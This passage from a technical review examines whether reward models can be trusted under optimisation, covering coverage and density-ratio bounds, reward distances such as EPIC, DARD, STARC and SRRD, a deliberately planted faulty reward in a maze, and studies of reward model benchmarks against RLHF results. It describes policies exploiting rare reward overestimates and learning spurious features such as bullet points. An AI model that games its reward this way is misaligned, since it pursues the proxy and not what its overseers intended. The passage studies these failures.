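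An evaluator can know about rewards outside the sample only through another source of knowledge. For example, a programmer can read a hand-written reward function, and a proof checker can grade a proof that nobody has seen before. For learned rewards, Gleave and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to examine the inner workings of one reward model, then extending the conclusions to others at a small EPIC distance. That extension relies on their regret bound, so it still needs a modest K. Judging the trained policy's own responses is more direct, but then the evaluation is no longer purely offline.

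The policy can leave the sample unless the density ratio is limited. Best-of-n and a KL penalty both limit it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies no response's probability by more than exp(1/β). Without a penalty, the best policy can put all its probability on one response, and the ratio can be infinite.

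| Penalty strength β | Largest possible density ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million |

A strong penalty therefore makes the guarantee useful but leaves the policy little room to improve. Pessimistic methods, which discount high scores on poorly covered responses, can work with data that covers only one good policy. In games, policies can often reach a very wide range of positions and moves. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the example of Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reachable by some policy. A uniform data set would cover them all, but it would have to be enormous.

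Even when the density ratio is finite, a sample can miss the response altogether, as with the one-in-10,000 flaw.

A weak search may never find a response that the reward model overrates, but we can't rule this out without knowing the optimiser. If the starting model gives the response once in a trillion times, best-of-10,000 sampling has about one chance in 100 million of drawing it. A policy gradient run may still reach it if the reward model also rewards the intermediate steps, because each update makes the next step more likely. A guarantee based on weak search therefore holds only for one training procedure and a given amount of computing power, and a stronger optimiser can invalidate it even if the reward model stays the same.

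The remaining option is to assume that rewards outside the sample are related to those inside it, for example by smoothness. Gleave and colleagues point out that in a continuous space, a policy may visit only transitions that have zero probability under the coverage distribution. The rewards for those transitions could take any value without changing the EPIC distance. To rule this out, they assume that neither reward changes by more than L per unit of distance, so the error changes by at most 2L per unit. With L = 1, if the error is 0.01 at a sampled point, it is at most 0.11 at a point 0.05 away.

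This is plausible for the position of a robot's arm but much less so for text, because inserting the word "not" can turn a correct medical instruction into a dangerous one.

### Rewards built from known features

A small average error guarantees more about an optimised policy if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because the evaluator then needs to check the weights rather than every response. Ren and Xie call the density-ratio condition standard in offline reinforcement learning, and note that theorists can relax it by testing coverage only against candidate reward or value functions.

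Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its number of correct claims, c, and its number of false claims, f:

true reward = c − 2f

Suppose that in the evaluation sample every answer has as many false claims as correct ones, because longer answers contain more of both. The sample might contain answers with one of each, two of each and three of each, with true rewards of −1, −2 and −3. A reward model that computes −2c + f gives exactly the same scores, so it passes every test. It then prefers five false claims to five correct ones:

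| Answer | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 3 false (sampled) | −3 | −3 |
| 5 correct, 0 false (not sampled) | 5 | −10 |
| 0 correct, 5 false (not sampled) | −10 | 5 |

The sampled answers lie on a single line when c is plotted against f, so they determine the sum of the two weights but not the difference. Adding one answer with one correct claim and no false ones would expose the mistake, since its true reward is 1 and the model's score is −2. With exact labels, two answers are enough to determine both weights, and therefore the reward of every possible answer, provided neither (c, f) pair is a multiple of the other. The density ratio of an answer with five false claims is still infinite, but the model now gives that answer the correct reward.

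Real evaluations leave some error, and the amount of variation in each direction then determines how far it can grow. Let φ be the list of features, here (c, f), and let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the coverage distribution, a 2 × 2 table of the features' average squares and products. For a proxy that is also linear in the features, Cauchy-Schwarz gives

error on an answer ≤ √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ) × root mean squared error

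If half the sample has one correct claim and the other half has one false claim, a root mean squared error of 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.07 on the answer with five false claims. If instead 99% of the sample has one correct and one false claim and 1% has only one correct claim, the same measured error allows an error of 0.5 on that answer. Che explains the condition with pictures of points that are well spread, stretched along a line, or exactly on a line. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ measures the variation in the least covered direction. It is 0.5 for the first sample, 0.005 for the second, and zero when all the points lie on a line.

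Jiang and Xie prove corresponding results for estimates of a policy's long-run value. The data must cover every feature direction the policy uses, and the bound can be finite even if the density ratio is infinite. If only the policy's average matters, the data need only cover the direction of its average features. A policy that gives five correct claims half the time and five false ones the other half has average features of (2.5, 2.5), which lie on the sampled line. The faulty reward model correctly estimates the policy's average reward at −2.5, even though its estimates for the two answers are both badly wrong.

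If the pool of available examples lacks a feature direction that the best policy uses, no labelling strategy can recover it, even one that labels the whole pool. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) makes this point about choosing which examples to label.

Fixed data that cover every direction determine the reward, but they are not always enough to learn a whole policy, because the method must also work out the long-run consequences of actions. Che lists settings in which some tasks require an impractical amount of data even though the features can express every policy's long-run value and the data cover every direction.

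The guarantee depends on whether the features can express the reward. Lee and colleagues analyse rewards that the features can express only in part. If the remaining part depends only on the prompt, for instance because people rate all answers to pleasant questions more generously, fitting the differences in score between answers to the same prompt removes it. Fitting each score separately leaves an error term that more data may not eliminate. However, fitting differences can make the estimates noisier, so it is not always better.

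Omitting a feature of the response itself from the reward model is more dangerous. Suppose that inventing a source lowers an answer's true value by 10 points and that no sampled answer invents one. The sample covers c and f thoroughly, and a model that computes c − 2f fits it perfectly. An answer with five correct claims and an invented source scores 5, but its true value is −5. If a few sampled answers do invent sources, the measured error is small but not zero. Covering c and f does not limit that error elsewhere, so the density-ratio bound applies again. At a root mean squared error of 0.01, best-of-10,000 could raise the error to 1.

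A neural reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features, so an evaluator can measure coverage of those features. But the model learned them from limited data and may represent real and invented sources identically. Coverage would then look complete, because no direction in feature space separates the two kinds of source.

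## Do distances between reward functions still depend on coverage?

Average error counts differences between two reward functions even when those differences have no effect on behaviour, and better coverage cannot fix this. Several research groups have designed distances that ignore such differences. These distances still depend on coverage, either through the sample they average over or through the constant that turns a small distance into a bound on regret.

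### Potential shaping and rescaling

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus to the reward for every step from s to the next state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot is two steps from a goal, and the potential of a state is minus the number of steps remaining. With γ = 0.9, the first step towards the goal earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. The second earns 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the total is 2. If the robot stands still forever, it earns 0.2 at every step, and the discounted sum 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … is also 2. The discounted bonuses always add up to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the robot does, because the potentials of later states cancel. Shaping can therefore make learning easier without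 changing which policy is best.

Adding a constant to every reward is potential shaping with the same potential everywhere. As Gleave and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any addition other than potential shaping changes the best policies for some reward in some environment. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, shaping reduces to adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a given prompt.

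### The two steps of the EPIC distance

The EPIC distance is unaffected by shaping and rescaling. Its first step puts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of that reward:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × mean R(s′, A, S′) − mean R(s, A, S′) − γ × mean R(S, A, S′)

The action A is drawn at random from a chosen distribution over actions, and S and S′ are drawn independently from a chosen distribution over states. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The average for leaving s′ cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

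The second step computes the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution. The formula given earlier then converts this correlation into a distance.

Coverage therefore affects the distance in both steps. In the first, the distributions over states and actions determine the averages, and Gleave and colleagues took both distributions from the coverage sample in most of their experiments. In the second, coverage sets the weight of each transition in the correlation. They also calculated how much one wrong reward value can change the canonical form. If 1,000 states and 4 actions all have equal weight, changing the reward of one transition by 1 shifts the correction for shaping by at most 0.00025. If the state that the transition leads to has half the total weight, the shift can be 0.125. They recommend broad distributions for this reason. A state with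 zero probability in both steps has no effect on the distance.

The method is fast. For 25 comparisons in a simple task, a rough version took 17 seconds, while training policies took over four hours.

### A planted error in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They took coverage distributions from three policies: one that moves at random, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. They measured the distance from the true reward to four learned rewards. One was learned by regression on the true reward's values, one from preference comparisons and two from demonstrations.

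They also designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
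| Demonstrations (states only) | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Demonstrations (states and actions) | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

The distances are in thousandths, so 1,000 is the maximum. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.19.

The distance worked well for the four learned rewards. It ranked them in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and only the two closest to the true reward trained good policies. The same was true of policies trained in a second maze with the wall in a different place. A simpler measure, which correlates the total reward of whole episodes, depended much more on coverage. By that measure, the states-only demonstration reward was 22 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward under random coverage, but only about 1.5 times as far under expert coverage. However, the conditions were favourable,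 because the training labels contained no human error and the regression and preference rewards had learned from transitions drawn from a coverage distribution of the same kind.

Mirage had a smaller distance from the true reward than any learned reward did under both random and expert coverage, yet it trained one of the two worst policies in the table. Choosing between Mirage and the preference reward by either set of distances would have meant picking Mirage, with a return of −30.4 instead of −5.57. Under expert coverage, the distances did not distinguish Mirage from the true reward. Both were 0.05, and the true reward's distance from itself was above zero because the calculation is approximate.

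Under random coverage, the width of Mirage's confidence interval was a faint warning. The 95% interval ran from 3.5 to 35.2, compared with 68.3 to 69.1 for the preference reward. An interval that wide suggests that a few rare transitions dominate the result. There was no such warning under expert coverage, where the upper end of the interval was 0.09.

The mixture exposed Mirage because it happened to visit the planted spot. Its expert moves led around the wall, and its random moves led off the path to the goal. Unlike Gleave and colleagues, someone evaluating a learned reward would not know where to look.

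Mirage is an artificial worst case, and the experiment does not estimate how often learned rewards contain anything like it. The errors in the four learned rewards were widespread enough to show up under any of the three distributions. But a strong optimiser searches for rare, large overestimates like the one in Mirage, so good results on widespread errors are only limited reassurance.

### Deliberately bad coverage

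The same team also tried four coverage distributions they expected to be poor. The first drew the start state, action and next state separately from random play, so most of the transitions were physically impossible. The second used independent random numbers for positions and velocities. The third confined random play to a small square that excluded the goal, and the fourth followed a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

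| Coverage | Regression | Preferences | Demonstrations (states only) | Demonstrations (states and actions) | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions drawn separately | 128 | 147 | 573 | 771 | 42.4 |
| Independent random numbers | 398 | 433 | 541 | 628 | 0.06 |
| Small square | 705 | 463 | 713 | 558 | 0.03 |
| Route to the wrong corner | 206 | 349 | 710 | 669 | 0.05 |

In the small square, the regression reward ranked third among the four learned rewards, behind one that had produced a policy with a return of −30.7 when used for training. On the route to the wrong corner, only the two demonstration rewards swapped ranks, and both were bad. Mirage had the smallest distance in every row.

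Independent random sampling gives very broad coverage, but it failed to identify Mirage as a bad reward and narrowed the measured gap between good and bad rewards. It put most of the weight on transitions that no agent could make, such as teleporting. This supports the advice of Gleave and colleagues to use broad coverage of plausible transitions only, but an evaluator who follows it needs to know which transitions are plausible for a policy that does not exist yet.

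### Querying rewards on impossible transitions

Even if the coverage sample contains only real transitions, EPIC's first step also evaluates the reward on transitions that may be impossible. It draws S and S′ independently, so it can pair any state with any other. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward was not trained on such jumps and gives them arbitrary values. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room.

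Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of how the environment responds to actions. It replaces the canonical form with

R(s, a, s′) + mean [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The potentials still cancel, but the formula now uses mostly transitions that can occur. The exception is the last term, because S″ may not be reachable from S′ in one step. These two states are usually close together, though, so the error should be smaller than with a jump across the room.

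Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and Reacher, where a robot arm must reach a target. They hand-made one reward that was a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. They also trained a regression reward twice, once on real transitions and once on transitions with shuffled next states, like the ones EPIC queries. The distances below are in thousandths and use random coverage.

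| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression, shuffled transitions | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression, real transitions | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
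| Reacher | Regression, shuffled transitions | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Regression, real transitions | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

The shuffled training confirms their diagnosis. Once the regression reward had been trained on impossible transitions, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls dropped from 690 to 14.4, while the return hardly changed. Reacher is the fairer test, because in Bouncing Balls the researchers deliberately gave the reward networks an input that was unreliable on impossible transitions. In Reacher, EPIC rated the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, although the preference reward produced a far worse policy, while DARD ranked the two correctly.

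The size of the DARD distance was less informative. The preference reward had a distance of 63.5 in Reacher, where return collapsed, but a distance of 110 in Bouncing Balls, where return dropped only slightly. Expert coverage raised the distances for the regression and preference rewards in Reacher to 184 and 251, in the same order. Wulfe and colleagues explain that DARD is sensitive to coverage because the transitions it uses lie close to the coverage sample.

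EPIC includes impossible transitions, which is useful because they may become possible if the environment changes. DARD lacks this protection and relies on the environment responding to actions in much the same way after deployment. For example, the noisy hand-made reward has a DARD distance of zero, but if a change made the impossible transitions possible, an agent trained on that reward would be optimising noise.

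DARD also needs an accurate transition model. With a learned model and expert coverage in Reacher, the regression reward's distance fell from 184 to 143, so errors in the model can make rewards look more alike than they are. The distance also works poorly where neighbouring transitions have similar rewards, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues show this in PointMaze, the environment that contained Mirage.

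### Distances that limit regret from both sides

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) sets out two properties that a distance d between reward functions should have. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of policy π under rewards R₁ and R₂, and the range is the difference between the highest and lowest achievable J₁.

- **Soundness:** there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range × d(R₁, R₂).
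- **Completeness:** there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies rated this way by R₂ has J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range × d(R₁, R₂).

If a distance measure is sound, a small distance between two rewards guarantees a small loss. If it is complete, a large distance means that a large loss is possible for some pair of policies. The constants in these bounds may depend on the environment but not on the two rewards.

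EPIC has neither property. For example, in a world with two states, heads and tails, the agent goes left or right at each step, and a fair coin then determines the next state. The true reward is +1 for left or −1 for right, added to +100 if the coin lands heads or −100 if it lands tails. The proxy has the same coin rewards but swaps the rewards for left and right. Over a uniform sample of all eight transitions, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. The best policy for the proxy always goes right, which is the worst possible policy for the true reward.

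The sample includes everything, so coverage is not the problem here. The coin rewards dominate the correlation, but no policy can influence them. Gleave and colleagues' regret bound still holds, because it is proportional to the size of the true reward, which is about 100 here. Soundness, by contrast, depends on the loss relative to what a policy can gain or lose.

EPIC distance can also be misleadingly large when a proxy ranks all policies correctly. This happens if the proxy keeps the left and right rewards unchanged and drops the coin rewards, which puts it at an EPIC distance of 0.70 from the true reward.

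The distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, called STARC metrics, remove this kind of difference as well as shaping. One version first computes

average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as random play. It then scales each reward to length 1 and measures the distance between the two results. In the coin world, the average eliminates the coin rewards and leaves +1 and −1 for the true reward, against −1 and +1 for the proxy. With ordinary Euclidean length, the distance between them is 2, the maximum.

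Skalse and colleagues proved that all STARC metrics are sound and complete in finite environments, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with them up to constant factors. The proof represents each policy as a point and each reward as a direction. A reward ranks policies by how far they lie in its direction, so the worst possible loss from optimising one reward instead of another depends on the angle between their directions.

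EPIC's low value for the first coin proxy can still be right for some purposes, because EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics by design. If the agent could learn to influence the coin, the coin rewards that both functions share would matter far more than their difference over left and right. STARC measures distance under one environment's dynamics, and an evaluator who expects a different environment can use that environment's dynamics instead.

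### How much of STARC's advantage comes from coverage?

Skalse and colleagues tested their metrics on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they computed the distances and the regret of optimal policies. Using Euclidean length, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

These versions of EPIC and DARD gave all 4,096 combinations of state, action and next state equal weight, including impossible ones. Weighting each combination by its probability in the environment raised EPIC's correlation to 0.823 and DARD's to 0.831. This more plausible coverage closed over half of the gap. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure that is not a STARC metric but gives impossible transitions no weight in its final comparison. With one poor choice of weights and norms, EPIC's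 correlation was only 0.052.

The experiment tests the formulas well, but not the problem Mirage poses. The researchers knew both rewards exactly on every transition. They made most pairs by blending two random rewards in small steps, so the differences were spread across the whole environment instead of concentrated in one rarely visited spot.

### From the exact distance to a sampled one

Skalse and colleagues describe their work as "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards. This is fair for the exact distance in a finite environment, up to constant factors, but those factors can be large.

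Suppose there is one state and 10,000 actions. Half the actions are worth 1 and half 0, but the proxy gives one of the worthless actions a score of 2. The STARC distance, calculated as in the coin world, is about 0.04. A policy optimised for the proxy always takes the overrated action and loses the full range of true reward, so U must be at least 25. With a million actions, the distance falls to 0.004 and U must be at least 250. U still depends on the density ratio, because the distance weights all actions equally while the policy puts all its weight on one.

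In large environments, evaluators must also estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher, which has continuous states and actions, for four variations on the true reward. A version that differed only by potential shaping has an exact distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward, whose exact distance is 2. They suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it.

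The order was right, which they consider sufficient for ranking rewards, but it isn't sufficient for a guarantee. Exactly opposite rewards are 2 apart, and optimising one instead of the other can lose the whole range, so U is at least 0.5. Even if the theorem extended to continuous environments, a distance of 0.90 could not rule out losing 45% of the range, and 0.90 was the estimate for a reward that causes no loss.

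### When most transitions are missing

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator can look up either reward on any transition, but the true reward is often available only for recorded transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid. Its 100 cells have at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between them, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of these.

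EPIC's canonical form needs averages over all conceivable transitions, and missing values distort those averages. In an example with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues gave every step a reward of 1 and added random potential shaping in each of 1,000 trials. The canonical reward should be the same each time. Its standard deviation was 0 when every transition was recorded, 2.84 when a third were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

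The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over the next states that follow in the data. This leaves some shaping behind, so the formula adds four more averages to cancel it. Six of the eight terms then use transitions that follow the environment's dynamics, and the data are likely to contain those transitions.

The theoretical support is modest. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. The upper bound on the leftover shaping, relative to the size of the canonical reward, is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that the two rewards differ only by shaping, and that both samples contain the same transitions, including almost all those that follow the dynamics. The relative error also favours longer formulas, because it is divided by a quantity that grows with the number of terms.

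In experiments on a 20 × 20 grid and in Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped version of it, using separate samples for each, so the correct distance was 0. As coverage increased, SRRD approached 0 sooner than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions, and EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation that ignored shaping.

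This shows that SRRD can be used to detect equivalent rewards from sparse data, but not that it can be used to detect a harmful one. In a second experiment, the researchers used the distances to identify which agent had produced a reward, across seven domains including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. Neither experiment measured the return of policies trained on the rewards.

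Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their comparisons because of how much computation it needs. It requires the value of a fixed policy in every state, and they argue that computing this can take about as much work as the policy training that such distances are meant to avoid. SRRD needs less computation and handles gaps in the data, but it uses only the rewards in the data. If no recorded transition came near Mirage's planted spot, the recorded rewards would be identical to the true ones, and the SRRD distance would be zero.

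## Do reward model benchmarks predict the trained language model?

Developers of language models rarely compute distances of this kind because they have no true reward to measure from. Instead, they use benchmarks that measure ranking accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and responses. Since 2024, several teams have trained language models using reward models with different benchmark scores to test how well those scores predict the resulting language model's performance.

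### The coverage distribution of a benchmark

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Reward models score about 20 points lower on its successor, RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong |
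|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | The answer is incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request it should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | It lies outside a set of equally good answers |

About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions people have asked chatbots. The final score weights the six domains equally, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt.

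The responses come from about 20 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team used a variety because it had found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. For Safety, most recent models refused so reliably that the team needed unsafe models and simple jailbreaks to get enough bad responses. For Factuality, it combined errors that models made unprompted with errors it had told them to make. Reward models were worse at detecting the unprompted errors, so they would have scored higher on a benchmark with only the requested ones.

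Filtering then cut about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. In Factuality, the team dropped around 30% of the items because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about which response was accurate. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removes subtle errors that a reward model is likely to miss.

None of these choices depends on the policy a developer will later train, so the density ratio between that policy and the benchmark's responses is unknown and could be very large.

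### Best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues ran two validation studies. In the first, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had not yet had preference training, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The team then graded the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

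This is a strong result on a large sample, but the 0.87 applies to a fairly weak language model with plenty of room for improvement. When the team generated responses with stronger models, too many of the 16 responses were already correct for the choice of reward model to matter much.

In the second study, the team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on each of 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The team reported the best checkpoint it found for each reward model.

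| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy and its prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Started from Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark led to as good a PPO result as one that scored 68.5. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored 55.5, and the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result within the group is −0.26. The preference data may have limited the PPO results, since direct preference optimisation on the same data reached only 60.3.

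The mismatched reward models did worse, although they include the highest scorers on the benchmark. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, which is a small mismatch because both models descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The top scorer on the benchmark also gave the best result in best-of-16, but PPO on it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. One of the deliberately bad reward models, trained on reversed preferences, did better. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.0325 did not close the gap. The other two mismatched reward models started from a Tulu model but were trained only on the Skywork data set, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs.

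Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result. This depends almost entirely on the reward model that scored 6.1, without which the correlation is 0.21. Leaving out all three deliberately bad reward models changes the correlation to −0.72. For the remaining 14 models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is about 0.65.

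Other benchmarks predict the trained language model's performance no better than RewardBench 2 does. Their scores for these 17 reward models have correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores, and the three Llama-based reward models score highest on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the reward model itself.

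### Why selection is easier to predict than training

Best-of-16 closely resembles the benchmark. In both, a reward model scores a few ordinary responses to one prompt, and only the top-ranked one matters. Best-of-16 makes any response at most 16 times as likely as it was under the starting model, and the KL divergence from that model is at most 1.8 nats.

In PPO, every update changes the responses that the reward model scores next, and a KL penalty of β = 0.05 allows far larger density ratios. The outcome also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but prove that it can be a poor choice for policy gradient training, for a reason that has little to do with coverage.

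### Human votes on nine trained models

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) noted that accuracy on a fixed data set, the usual test, had not been validated as a predictor of the trained language model's performance. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to provide that validation with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Part of it consists of 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 leading models of the time, labelled by the votes of 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The rest is 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same model. The team left out most prompts that the model almost always or almost never got right.

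For the validation, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, the team paired each prompt's top-scoring response with another of the 16 and trained the language model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

Scores on the benchmark correlated with the votes at 0.77. Accuracy on individual human choices predicted the votes best, while how well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of the 20 models barely predicted them. A reward model's accuracy in its worst category predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

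With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category on the same nine models, so the highest correlations are probably partly due to chance. The trained models differed only modestly, and four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained model, within the margin of error.

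This training was also closer to best-of-16 than to PPO. The reward models scored only the starting model's responses, not the trained policy's. The 0.77 is therefore better evidence about choosing training data than about reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may cause more overoptimisation or require different qualities in a reward model.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

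Some newer reward models are language models that compare two responses, write out reasons and then give a verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, and found that their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They then used each one to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but its average score on science, coding, instruction-following and general tasks collapsed with RRM-32B.

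Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the written reasons. In their illustration, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One response is sympathetic and also uses bullet points, while the other is clinical. A reward model may correctly prefer the first response but do so because of the bullet points, and a policy trained with that reward model will learn to write bullet points. As with the correct and false claims in the earlier example, the labels can't show whether the reward model relies on the sympathy or the bullet points, but written reasons can if they actually determine the verdict.

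The team therefore devised a stricter score that counts a verdict as correct only if the reasons also match a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and judged the matches, and it agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 53. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, RRM-32B scored 30.6% by this measure and Qwen3-14B scored 44.5%.

Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with the training results at 0.366, while the stricter score correlated at 0.947. Both correlations are based on seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly influences them. Recalculating them from the published scores without RRM-32B gives a less striking result.

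| Benchmark | Label accuracy, all seven | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Labels and reasons, all seven | Labels and reasons, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The stricter score is still ahead on all three benchmarks, and a developer would want a test that catches a reward model like RRM-32B. But most of the apparent failure of label accuracy comes from that one model. The other six models are not independent, because they are two Qwen models, each in its original form and after two kinds of further training, one that rewarded correct verdicts and one that also required correct reasons.

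The reward models trained for correct reasons produced the best policies at both sizes. The results of training only for correct verdicts fit the theory less well. This training lowered the larger Qwen model's stricter score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy was slightly better (59.4 against 59.1). For the smaller model, the score rose slightly and the policy got slightly worse. These differences are small enough to be noise.

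*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models as judges and found a similar gap using reasons written by people. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini gave far fewer of the human annotators' reasons. In one example, where the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters, o3-mini credited a response for its emoji and for labelling itself "Under 100 Characters", and it missed all four human reasons. The larger o3 checked the actual lengths and found three of the four.

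### Six reward models and a very small policy

Even best-of-16 results can be hard to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from users with known individual needs. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those needs and one that deliberately avoided them but was otherwise good. The best reward model tested reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area.

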